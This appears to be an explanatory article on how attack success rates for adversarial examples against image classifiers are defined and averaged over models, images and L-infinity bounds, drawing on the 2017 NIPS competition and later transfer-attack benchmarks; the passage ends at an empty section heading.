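# Attack success rate for adversarial examples: averaging over models and test images under an L-infinity bound

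## What does an attack success rate measure?

Attack success rate is the share of deliberately altered inputs that cause a machine-learning model to make the kind of error an attacker wants. The attacker, nearly always a researcher, slightly changes each image in a test set, feeds the altered images to a model and counts the errors. If the model mislabels 640 of 1,000 altered photographs, the rate is 64%. The measure comes from research on image classifiers, where published rates are often averaged over several models as well as many images.

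An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values, computes a score for each label in a fixed list, and outputs the label with the highest score. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 labels in the version that most of this research uses. Developers train a classifier by showing it labelled pictures, computing a loss (a number that grows as the model gives the true label less probability), and adjusting the model's internal weights to reduce the loss. The same calculation, with the weights held fixed and the picture free to vary, gives a gradient that shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. Anyone who has the gradient can tell whether to brighten or darken each pixel to make the model do worse.

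In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave the name "adversarial examples" to pictures altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. They changed photographs so little that a person could hardly see the difference, and AlexNet, a well-known classifier, labelled a whole set of them "ostrich". Random changes reduce accuracy far less. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time under random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero.

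### Why an example made on one model works on another

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, which someone attacking a commercial service does not have. The attacker instead computes adversarial examples on a surrogate model, which they can inspect, and then tests them on the target model. If the examples also succeed against the target, they transfer. The success rate on the surrogate itself is called the white-box success rate, and it is usually much higher than the rate on the target.

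Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and a third network on the second half. Adversarial examples that all fooled one of the first two networks also fooled the other 26.2% of the time and the third 5.9% of the time. The 5.9% is low, given that the networks got about 2% of the unaltered digits wrong. When the researchers enlarged the same changes by more than half, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size still caused errors on fewer than 3% of digits.

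Researchers still dispute why this happens. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started from a linear score, in which the model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by ε × m × n. The change grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave in a largely linear way and that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation that fools one model tends to fool others.

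The argument fits small models better than large ones. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five ImageNet classifiers and found their gradients almost at right angles to one another, which is hard to reconcile with shared weights. The models did share the rough outline of the region in which each still gave the correct label, at least in the plane plotted around one photograph. An image outside that region for one model was usually outside it for the others.

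In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace the cause to the data. Pictures contain faint patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse, and any two models are likely to learn many of the same ones. To test this, they altered each training picture until a standard model gave it a different label, relabelled it to match, and trained a new model on the result. The whole training set looked mislabelled to a person, yet the new model did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

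Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) offer a newer explanation in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They observe that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and changing one disturbs others. Models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. In small artificial networks, the transfer of attacks between models rose from 5% to 98% as those overlaps converged. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, favour the same explanation but acknowledge that the field has no consensus on the basic mechanism.

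Although these accounts disagree, they all hold that transfer depends on what two models have in common, which matters more for interpreting a success rate. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that the rate depended strongly on the pairing of surrogate and target, and warns that a low rate may reflect a poor match rather than a robust target. The choice of surrogate can also raise the rate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that surrogates whose training included adversarial examples produce perturbations that work across a wide range of model families. A transfer rate therefore describes a combination of attack, surrogate and target.

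### The L-infinity bound

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and count the new label as a success. To rule that out, researchers cap the size of the change. The most common cap is the L-infinity bound, written ε, which limits the largest change to any single pixel value. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and i runs over all the pixel values, then

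max_i |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε.

Take an image of just three grey pixels, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), with ε = 16.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Largest change | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 200 | 250 | – | – |
| Altered image A | 116 | 184 | 255 | 16 | yes |
| Altered image B | 100 | 200 | 233 | 17 | no |

Image A passes even though all three pixels have changed, by a total of 37 steps. Image B fails because one pixel has changed by 17. The bound applies to each pixel separately, regardless of how many change. It defines a box around the original image, in which pixel 1 can range from 84 to 116, pixel 2 from 184 to 216, and pixel 3 from 234 to 255, the top of the scale.

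Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write the same bound as 16/255, or about 0.063. Xiaosen Wang, Ge and colleagues use this setting in their benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (February 2026), and call it common practice. Their images measure 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers, and the attacker may shift each number by up to 16 steps. An MNIST digit has 784 numbers, so by the linear argument above, the same ε would move the larger image's score 192 times as far if the weights had the same average size.

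### How an attack fills the box

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)),

where y is the true label and L the loss. If the gradient in the three-pixel example has the signs plus, minus, plus, FGSM produces 116, 184 and 266, and after trimming to the end of the scale, 255. That is image A, a corner of the box.

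Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. After each one, it recomputes the gradient and moves any pixel outside the box back to the edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the loss ended at similar values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

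An attack's success rate can depend on whether it is tested on the model that supplies the gradient (a white-box attack) or on a different model (a transfer attack). In a benchmark by Xiaosen Wang and colleagues, the gradient came from a surrogate model, ResNet-50, which is a common ImageNet classifier. On ResNet-50 itself, the single-step attack FGSM had a success rate of 49.2%, and its iterated form, which works like PGD, reached 99.6%. On a different classifier, VGG-16, FGSM did better than the iterated attack, with 54.6% compared to 36.5%. The usual explanation is that repeated steps fit the change too closely to the surrogate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of methods designed to prevent this.

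### Which error the attacker wants

An untargeted attack succeeds if f(x′), the label that the target model gives the altered image, differs from the true label y. A targeted attack succeeds if f(x′) = t, where t is the target class, a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. On ImageNet, 999 labels count as success for an untargeted attack, but only one does for a targeted attack. Targeted attacks use the same methods as untargeted ones, except that they lower the loss for t.

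Early papers had no settled name for the measure. Szegedy and colleagues, and later Goodfellow and colleagues, reported error rates on adversarial inputs. For instance, FGSM with ε at a quarter of the pixel scale gave a simple MNIST classifier an error rate of 99.9%. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported a "success rate" of 97.10% for targeted attacks, measured on the network they were attacking. They limited how many pixels could change, so the figure has no ε. A few months later, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) reserved "success rate" for errors on the surrogate and used "transferability" for errors on the target, which many papers now call the attack success rate.

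"Fooling rate" is another name from the same period. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single pattern that would change the label of any photograph it was added to, without changing any pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They defined the fooling rate as the share of photographs whose label changed, whether or not the original label was correct. A pattern computed on the classifier VGG-19 changed 77.8% of that model's labels, and between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels given by five other networks. Gu and colleagues later defined the fooling rate differently, counting only examples that had already succeeded on the surrogate.

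The most important distinction is between untargeted and targeted transfer, which Liu and colleagues scored separately. They picked 100 ImageNet photographs that all five of their classifiers labelled correctly, made adversarial versions on one classifier and tested them on the other four. Untargeted examples made on VGG-16 caused errors in 78% to 95% of cases, depending on the model tested. Targeted examples made on VGG-16 produced the chosen label in only 1% or 2% of cases, and no pairing of the five models did better than 4%. The changes to the images had a root-mean-square size of about 23 steps on the 0–255 scale, more than a bound of 16 would permit. Attacking four models at once and testing on the fifth raised targeted success to between 11% and 46%, but with even larger changes. Two attacks with the same untargeted success rate could therefore have very different targeted success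 rates.

### Who uses the number

Researchers who design attacks use the success rate to rank them. The absolute level hardly matters for ranking, provided that every attack is tested with the same surrogate, targets, images and bound. Xiaosen Wang and colleagues built their benchmark because many earlier papers had not kept these equal. In their common test, an attack called GRA averaged 67.9% over thirteen models and defences, including the surrogate, compared with 27.7% for iterated FGSM. This supports the claim that GRA is the better attack under those conditions, but 67.9% is not the chance that GRA defeats some other model.

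When people compare how well models resist attack, a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It kept 64% accuracy against examples transferred from other models, a weaker attack, but only 46% against the strongest attacks computed on the network itself.

To judge the danger to a deployed system, we need the attack's success rate on that system, measured with the access a real attacker would have. Papernot and colleagues came close to this in 2016, when classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google mislabelled 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of their adversarial examples. But the researchers had trained these classifiers through their own accounts, and the attack needed to query each one for labels to build a surrogate model. The changes in the MetaMind test were also large,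 at 0.3 of the pixel scale, nearly five times 16/255.

Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai.com, a commercial labelling service, without knowing its training data or querying it to build a surrogate. Of the targeted examples they had made using several models at once, 76% drew labels unrelated to the true content, and 18% drew labels they subjectively judged close to the one they had chosen. Which figure matters depends on the attacker's goal. A wrong label may be enough to get a banned picture past a filter, but making the service report a particular object requires a label close to the chosen one, which was much rarer.

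## How does the formula average over models and images?

In 2017 Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, ran a competition on adversarial examples for the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). Teams could submit attacks, which altered images, or defences, which were classifiers meant to label altered images correctly. The organisers ran every attack on a secret set of 5,000 photographs and gave the results to every defence. An attack earned one point each time a defence mislabelled one of its images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, define the score of an untargeted attack a as

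score(a) = (1 / (|D| · N)) · Σ_d Σ_k [d(a(I_k)) ≠ y_k].

I_k is the k-th image, y_k is its true label, and a(I_k) is the altered version that the attack produces. Each defence d is a target model, and d(a(I_k)) is the label it gives the altered image. The square bracket equals 1 if this label differs from y_k and 0 if they match. The inner sum runs over all N images, and the outer sum runs over D, the model pool, which is the set of defences that the average covers. Dividing the total by |D| · N, where |D| is the number of defences, gives the share of all defence–image pairs in which the defence mislabels the altered image.

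The winner's figures show the formula at work. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, earned 410,363 points and a score of 0.7816. Dividing the points by the score gives 525,000 pairs, which is 105 defences times 5,000 images. (Teams had submitted 107 defences. The other two presumably failed to label every image, which disqualified them from scoring attacks.)

For targeted attacks, the organisers also supplied a target class t_k for each image, and a point required exactly that label:

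score(a) = (1 / (|D| · N)) · Σ_d Σ_k [d(a(I_k, t_k)) = t_k].

TSAIL won this track too, but with only 211,161 points, or 0.402.

### What the competition's rules add to the formula

The formula does not include ε, so the organisers enforced the bound separately. After an attack had run, they clipped any pixel value that differed from the original by more than ε to the nearest allowed value, as PGD does after each step. This prevented attacks from gaining an advantage by exceeding the bound.

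Each attack had 500 seconds for a batch of 100 images and scored zero on any image it failed to deliver, for example because it crashed. The organisers assumed that every defence would label a missing image correctly, which kept the image in the denominator. Suppose an attack crashes on a tenth of the images and succeeds on 80% of the remaining image-defence pairs. It scores 72% under this rule, but a researcher who dropped the missing images would report 80%. The organisers excluded any defence that left any image unlabelled, so that attackers would neither gain nor lose by making a defence crash.

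For each batch, the competition organisers drew ε at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, and gave the attack the chosen value. The competition score is therefore an average over bounds as well as over models and images. An attack that succeeded 60%, 75%, 85% and 90% of the time at the four bounds would score 77.5% if the batches were split evenly among them.

Later work mostly dropped this third average. The winners, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), fixed ε at 16/255 for their main experiments in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. That bound has since become the usual choice, and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), which proposes a new attack, also uses it. Some work uses other bounds: *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018)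 describes a successor to the 2017 competition with nearly identical rules but a fixed bound of 32/255.

TSAIL's 78.2% is thus not comparable with a rate measured at 16/255, where the same attack would probably have succeeded more often. When Dong and colleagues varied ε from 1/255 to 40/255 in a test on one unseen model, the success rate rose roughly in proportion to ε.

Another contest from 2018 set no bound on the size of the changes. According to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Targeted Attack Track)*, the organisers measured how far each attack had to move an image to succeed and took the median over images, so a lower score was better. They used the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared changes) and tested attacks against the five best defences at the time. If an attack failed on an image, they assigned it the distance from that image to a plain grey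 one. The median score cannot be converted into a success rate without the individual distances.

### A worked example

Take five altered images and four target models, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Share of models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Image 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Image 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
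| Image 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| Image 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Success rate | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 50% |

Ten of the twenty pairs are successes, so the score is 50%. Averaging the four success rates in the bottom row also gives 50%, as does averaging the five shares in the right-hand column. Both averages always equal the score when every model is tested on the same images, because both add up the same cells and divide by the same total.

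Researchers describe the calculation both ways. Preferred Networks, whose team came fourth in the 2017 attack track, described the score as the average of the submitted defences' misclassification rates, which are the entries in the bottom row. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) computes the share of models in the pool that a single altered input fools, which is one entry in the right-hand column. In a full table, averaging the bottom row gives the same number as averaging the right-hand column.

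The agreement breaks down when models have different denominators. Suppose that model D had already mislabelled images 1 and 4 before the attack, and that the researchers therefore leave those two images out of model D's count. Model D now has no successes on three images. There are three ways to average what remains:

- Averaging the models' success rates (60%, 60%, 40% and 0%) gives 40%.
- Dividing all successes by all remaining pairs, 8 out of 18, gives 44.4%.
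- Averaging the images' shares (100%, 75%, 50%, 0% and 0%) gives 45%.

All three averages are valid, but they measure slightly different things. The 40% average weights every model equally, even one with few images left. The 44.4% average gives more weight to models with more images, and the 45% average weights every image equally. A paper that excludes images model by model needs to state which average it uses. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing 1,000 images that all seven of their models classified correctly before any attack.

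Missing results can also distort a comparison of means. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) trained a network to generate universal perturbations (single patterns that work on many photographs) and compared them with the earlier patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They averaged their own results over seven models but the earlier ones over only six, because they had no figure for ResNet-50. For patterns computed on the classifier VGG-F, the means were 63.7% for the new method and 57.6% for the old one. Over the six shared models, the new method's mean rises to 65.9%, so the mismatch had understated its lead. For patterns computed on ResNet-152, the mismatch had overstated the lead, because the new method's mean falls from 64.4% to 62.9% over the shared models, against 53.3% for the old one. The new method leads in every case here, but if the means were closer, a single missing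 model could change which method came out ahead.

### One mean, several patterns

A mean of 50% is compatible with very different tables. Half of the images might fool every model while the other half fool none. Or every image might fool half of the models. Three other scores help to distinguish such cases:

- The *all-models score* is the share of images that fool every model in the pool.
- The *any-model score* is the share of images that fool at least one model.
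- The *minimum over models* is the success rate on the model where the attack does worst. For an attack, this is the worst-case score.

| Pattern of successes | Mean | Minimum over models | All-models score | Any-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example above | 50% | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Half of the images fool every model, the rest fool none | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Every image fools half of the models, and each model falls equally often | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
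| Every image fools the same half of the models | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The all-models score can never exceed the minimum, because an image that fools every model counts as a success on each of them. The minimum cannot exceed the mean, and the mean cannot exceed the any-model score. Adding a model to the pool can lower the minimum and the all-models score but never raise them, and it can raise the any-model score but never lower it. The mean can move either way. A minimum over 105 models is therefore not directly comparable to a minimum over five.

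Most papers publish one success rate per model, which is enough to calculate the mean and the minimum. The all-models score requires the full table. Without it, a reader can tell only that the score is at most the minimum and at least 100% minus the sum of the models' failure rates.

The mean success rate over models can be much higher than the share of images that fool every model. In *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, Jingkang Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) computed adversarial examples on four MNIST classifiers at once, with ε at 0.2 of the pixel scale. They tested the examples on the same four classifiers, so the results are white-box and do not measure transfer. When the attack weighted the four models equally, its success rates were 99.0%, 99.9%, 58.9% and 65.0%. The mean is 80.7%, but only 48.2% of the images fooled all four models.

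The four rates alone show only that the all-models score lies between about 23% and 59%. If successes on the different models were independent, the score would be the product of the rates, about 38%. The actual score is higher, which suggests that the attack often failed on the same images against both of the harder models.

Jingkang Wang and colleagues then changed the attack's objective so that, after each step, it gives more weight to the models the attack still fails to fool. A penalty keeps all the weight from going to one model. The success rates became 97.5%, 99.6%, 92.6% and 94.2%. On average, the rate fell by less than one percentage point on the two easy models and rose by 31 points on the two hard ones. The mean rose to 96.0%, and the all-models score nearly doubled, to 90.2%.

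*Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) reports both the mean and the all-models score, and treats the all-models score as the most important measure of an attack on several models.

### Mean and worst case in the 2017 results

The organisers of the 2017 competition ranked attacks by the mean. Afterwards they also computed each untargeted attack's worst-case score:

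worst(a) = min_d (1/N) · Σ_k [d(a(I_k)) ≠ y_k].

This is the same double sum, but with a minimum over defences instead of an average. The defence that gives the minimum may differ between attacks.

| Place | Team | Mean score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| 2 | Sangxia | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| 3 | Stanford & Sun | 77.4% | 27.2% |
| 4 | iwiwi | 76.9% | 13.5% |
| 5 | toshi_k | 75.6% | 33.2% |
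| 44 | FGSM (organisers' baseline) | 34.6% | 1.7% |

Ranking by worst-case score would put Sangxia above TSAIL, which had led by 2,514 points out of 525,000, or about half a percentage point. TSAIL fooled its hardest defence on only 682 of the 5,000 images, while Sangxia fooled its own hardest defence on 1,706. Among these five teams, toshi_k would move from fifth place to second.

Such differences barely change the mean because each defence has a weight of only 1/105. If TSAIL had reached 34.1% on its hardest defence, its mean would have risen by 0.2 percentage points, so a team trying to win had little reason to work on its hardest defence.

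The designs of the two attacks may explain part of the gap. Both attacks computed examples on several surrogates at once. TSAIL's used momentum, so each step followed a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one, and it kept the weights it gave its eight surrogates fixed. Sangxia Huang, who competed alone, removed undefended surrogates from the later steps once the attack had fooled them, so those steps focused more on the resistant ones. This resembles the shifting weights of Jingkang Wang and colleagues, but Huang also applied random transformations to the images, and no experiment separates the two effects.

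The same reversal appears in the 2026 benchmark by Xiaosen Wang and colleagues, which also tested nineteen attacks that transform the image before computing each gradient, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, had a higher mean than STM, which blends in a restyled copy (74.0% against 73.0%). On its worst target, however, BSR succeeded only 32.4% of the time, compared with 41.8% for STM. MFI, which mixes in fine detail from other pictures, ranks tenth by the mean, at 67.8%, but second by the minimum, at 44.7%. OPS ranks first on both measures, at 91.2% and 60.9%. The choice of score matters most in the middle of the table, where attacks have similar means.

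### Why every targeted attack scored zero

All 65 targeted attacks in the 2017 competition had a worst-case score of zero, meaning that for each attack, at least one defence never gave the chosen label. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that this score was not useful for targeted attacks.

Sharma and colleagues ran tests that help to explain the zeros. They tried TSAIL's targeted method, limited to ten steps, on seven models. It produced the chosen label 99.7% and 87.4% of the time on two models that had served as surrogates, and at most 0.12% of the time on each of the other five, which included the two best defences of 2017. The mean over all seven is 27%, nearly all of it from the two surrogates.

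TSAIL's winning score of 40.2% probably had a similar origin. The team had seen no targeted transfer in its own experiments, so it aimed its attack at well-known public models in the hope that defenders had built on them. If that is right, the score mostly reflects how many defenders used those models, and is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on unfamiliar ones.

The minimum success rate can hide improvements to an attack when some models still resist it. Sharma and colleagues improved the attack by smoothing the gradients and randomly resizing the image at each step. Targeted success on three of the five unfamiliar models rose from almost nothing to between 46% and 62%, and the mean over all seven models rose to 48%. The minimum rose only from 0% to 0.1%, because two new defences still resisted the attack almost completely.

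### Which score matters to an attacker?

The mean is the relevant figure for an attacker who will face one unknown model, provided that the pool resembles the models in use. TSAIL's attack had a 78.2% chance of success against a randomly chosen defence from the 2017 pool on a randomly chosen image. If some models are more common than others, the attacker should weight each model by how common it is. In the worked example, if model C handles 70% of the traffic and the other three models handle 10% each, the attacker's chance of success is 44% instead of 50%.

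The minimum matters when a defender can test several models against a public attack and deploy the one that resists it best. With the 2017 pool to choose from, that defender could have cut TSAIL's success rate from 78.2% to 13.6%, but Sangxia's only to 34.1%. An attacker who expected this response should have preferred Sangxia's attack, despite its slightly lower mean. An attacker who can choose the target will instead look for the model where the attack does best, so neither the mean nor the minimum matters to them.

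Other situations call for scores that papers rarely report. The all-models score is relevant when someone needs one banned picture to get past every filter on several platforms, and the any-model score is relevant when getting past any one filter is enough.

All of these scores assume one altered version of each image, but a real attacker may be able to try several. Suppose each version fools half of the models in a pool. Two versions that fool opposite halves together defeat the whole pool, but if every version fools the same half, more attempts don't help. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore count the fewest altered versions that together fool a chosen share of the pool, and divide that count by the number of models.

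They tested this measure on twenty MNIST classifiers of varied design, which they trained further on labels from a single "teacher" model. The shared training made the models' weaknesses more alike, so substantially fewer versions were needed to fool 85% of the pool. The mean success rate against individual models hardly changed.

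## What counts as a success?

The scoring formula from the 2017 competition awards a point even for an image that the model would have mislabelled without any attack. Some researchers therefore use other rules, which can give very different rates for the same attack on the same images.

### Four definitions

As before, y is an image's true label, and f(x) and f(x′) are the target model's labels before and after the attack. The surrogate model's labels are s(x) and s(x′). If #[…] stands for the number of test images that meet a condition, and N for the number of all test images, the four rates are:

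- *Raw rate:* #[f(x′) ≠ y] / N
- *Label-change rate:* #[f(x′) ≠ f(x)] / N
- *Clean-correct rate:* #[f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y] / #[f(x) = y]
- *Conditional transfer rate:* #[s(x) = f(x) = y, s(x′) ≠ y and f(x′) ≠ y] / #[s(x) = f(x) = y and s(x′) ≠ y]

The table uses ten photographs of cats as an example. A 1 means success, a 0 means failure, and a dash means the rule excludes the image.

| Image | Target, before → after | Surrogate, before → after | Raw | Label change | Clean-correct | Conditional |
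|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat → dog | cat → dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | cat → fox | cat → dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | cat → cat | cat → fox | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | cat → cat | cat → cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 5 | cat → cat | cat → cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 6 | cat → cat | fox → fox | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 7 | dog → dog | cat → dog | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 8 | dog → fox | cat → fox | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 9 | fox → fox | cat → dog | 1 | 0 | – | – |
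| 10 | dog → cat | cat → dog | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| Rate | | | 5/10 = 50% | 4/10 = 40% | 2/6 = 33% | 2/3 = 67% |

The rules differ mainly in how they treat the last four images, which the target misclassified before the attack. The raw rate counts images 7 and 9 as successes, although the target's prediction did not change. The label-change rate counts image 10 as a success, although the attack corrected the target's mistake. If the target had labelled all ten images correctly before the attack, the first three rates would be identical.

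Transfer researchers often use the raw rate, sometimes alongside a stricter definition in words. Xiaosen Wang and colleagues describe an attack as turning a correct answer into a wrong one, f(x) = y ≠ f(x′), but their success rate formula includes only the second condition, f(x′) ≠ y.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the label-change rate the "fooling rate". *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) also defines an adversarial example by a change of label. This rule needs no true labels, which helps when the target uses its own list of labels.

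*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* uses the clean-correct rate. Its detectors classify inputs as either real or fake, and the attacks try to get fakes classified as real. Each detector's denominator contains only the fakes it caught before the attack. The paper excludes the rest because detectors differ in how many fakes they miss without an attack, and those misses should not count in the attack's favour.

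*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) also requires that the attack fooled the surrogate. Some earlier work used a joint probability, which divides the same successes by all images and gives 2 out of 10, or 20%, in the example. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny objects that the joint figure depends on how accurate both models are and how well the attack works on the surrogate, so it does not isolate transfer.

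The conditional rate also has a weakness, because it doesn't measure how often the attack fools the surrogate. Suppose a second attack fools the surrogate on all of images 1 to 5 and the target on three of them. Its conditional rate is 60%, lower than the first attack's 67%, yet it fools the target on three images instead of two. The conditional rate is more useful to an attacker who tests each example on the surrogate and discards the failures.

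Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, include only images that both models classify correctly before the attack, but do not require the attack to fool the surrogate. This gives 2 out of 5, or 40%, in the example. They use the same denominator for targeted attacks.

### How clean errors enter the raw rate

The raw rate mixes two groups of images. Let e be the clean error, the share of unaltered images that the target already gets wrong. Let r be the share of those images that stay wrong after the attack, and c the clean-correct rate. Out of N images, e·N were wrong already, and e·r·N of them remain wrong. The other (1 − e)·N were right, and the attack turns (1 − e)·c·N of them into errors. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives the raw rate R:

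R = e·r + (1 − e)·c.

In the example, e is 40%, r is 75% and c is 33%, so R = 30% + 20% = 50%. More than half of the attack's apparent successes were mistakes the target had already made.

Papers that report R and e rarely report r. But r must lie between 0 and 1, which limits what c can be:

(R − e) / (1 − e) ≤ c ≤ R / (1 − e),

with 0 as the lower limit if the left side is negative. The lower limit applies when every earlier mistake persists. The truth is usually nearer to that end, since an untargeted attack pushes images away from their true labels and would correct a mistake only by accident.

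The fall in accuracy is another quantity, equal to R − e. In the example it is 10 percentage points, because the target's accuracy drops from 60% to 50%. *SW-ProxyCE (2026)*, which studies attacks on models that read brain signals, points out that this fall differs from the clean-correct rate because an attack can also turn wrong answers into right ones.

### An attack that added almost nothing

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published enough detail in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* to apply these limits. They tested 23 transfer attacks, plus PGD as a baseline, against 11 defences on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with ε = 16/255. They scored attacks by the raw rate but also gave each target's accuracy on the unaltered photographs. The table shows their results for PGD run on the surrogate ResNet-50, and the limits on c calculated from those results.

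| Target model | Clean error (e) | Raw rate (R) | Possible clean-correct rate (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (standard network) | 0% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| ViT (standard network of a newer type) | 5.3% | 21.2% | 16.8–22.4% |
| DiffPure (cleans the image first) | 8.3% | 13.1% | 5.2–14.3% |
| AT (trained on adversarial examples) | 22.2% | 22.1% | 0–28.4% |
| FD (trained on adversarial examples) | 18.6% | 18.6% | 0–22.9% |

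PGD has a success rate of 22.1% against AT, but AT misclassifies 22.2% of the unaltered images. That is about 1,105 errors with the attack and 1,110 without it. Against FD, the success rate equals the error rate on unaltered images. The attack barely changed the number of errors for either model, but a reader who saw only the success rates would conclude that it defeats these models about a fifth of the time.

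For AT, c could be as high as 28.4%, but only if the attack corrected all 1,110 earlier mistakes and caused about as many new ones. If 95% of the earlier mistakes persisted, which seems more plausible, c would be 1.3%.

Other attacks did harm AT. RFA, which computes its examples on an adversarially trained surrogate, reached a raw rate of 62.0%. Even if AT still misclassified every image it had got wrong before the attack, RFA must have fooled it on at least 51% of the images it had classified correctly. The raw rates of 62.0% and 22.1% make RFA look less than three times as effective as PGD, but AT's error rate before the attack accounts for most of the PGD figure.

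A raw rate can fall below the clean error. NRP, a defence that tries to remove perturbations before the classifier sees the image, misclassified 9.8% of the unaltered images but only 2.0% of those altered by an attack called GAP. Since e·r cannot exceed R, the attack must have corrected at least about four-fifths of NRP's earlier mistakes. Zhao and colleagues attribute NRP's strength against attacks of this kind to its training on similar perturbations. That training may also be why it handled these altered images better than unaltered ones.

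To avoid clean errors, Zhao and colleagues chose only photographs that four standard networks (Inception-v3, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19) all labelled correctly. The clean error is therefore zero for those four networks, but not necessarily for other models. The four did not include ViT or any of the defences. Excluding the commercial service discussed below, the defences had clean errors of 2.0% to 23.0% on these photographs.

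The benchmark by Xiaosen Wang and colleagues shows signs of the same problem. Iterated FGSM succeeded 5.9% of the time against one defence, HGD, but 39.7% of the time against an adversarially trained model. Other weak attacks also scored about 40% on that model, so this floor is probably clean error. A defence called RS has a similar floor at about 26%. If both floors are clean error, they account for about 5 points of iterated FGSM's 27.7% average over thirteen models. They would also add about 5 points to the averages of stronger attacks, so the ranking would stay the same but the averages would be too high.

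One of several ways to deal with this is to keep the raw formula but use only images that every system in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. On those images, the raw rate equals c. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Hanrui Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) takes this approach and also reports clean accuracy.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, also select images that all their target models classify correctly, but they report the targets' accuracy under attack instead of a success rate. They reason that a proper success rate requires such images, which makes it awkward to add a target later. Accuracy under attack is 1 − R, so it still includes clean errors. But readers are likely to compare it with accuracy on unaltered images, which makes those errors harder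 to overlook.

### When the target has its own labels

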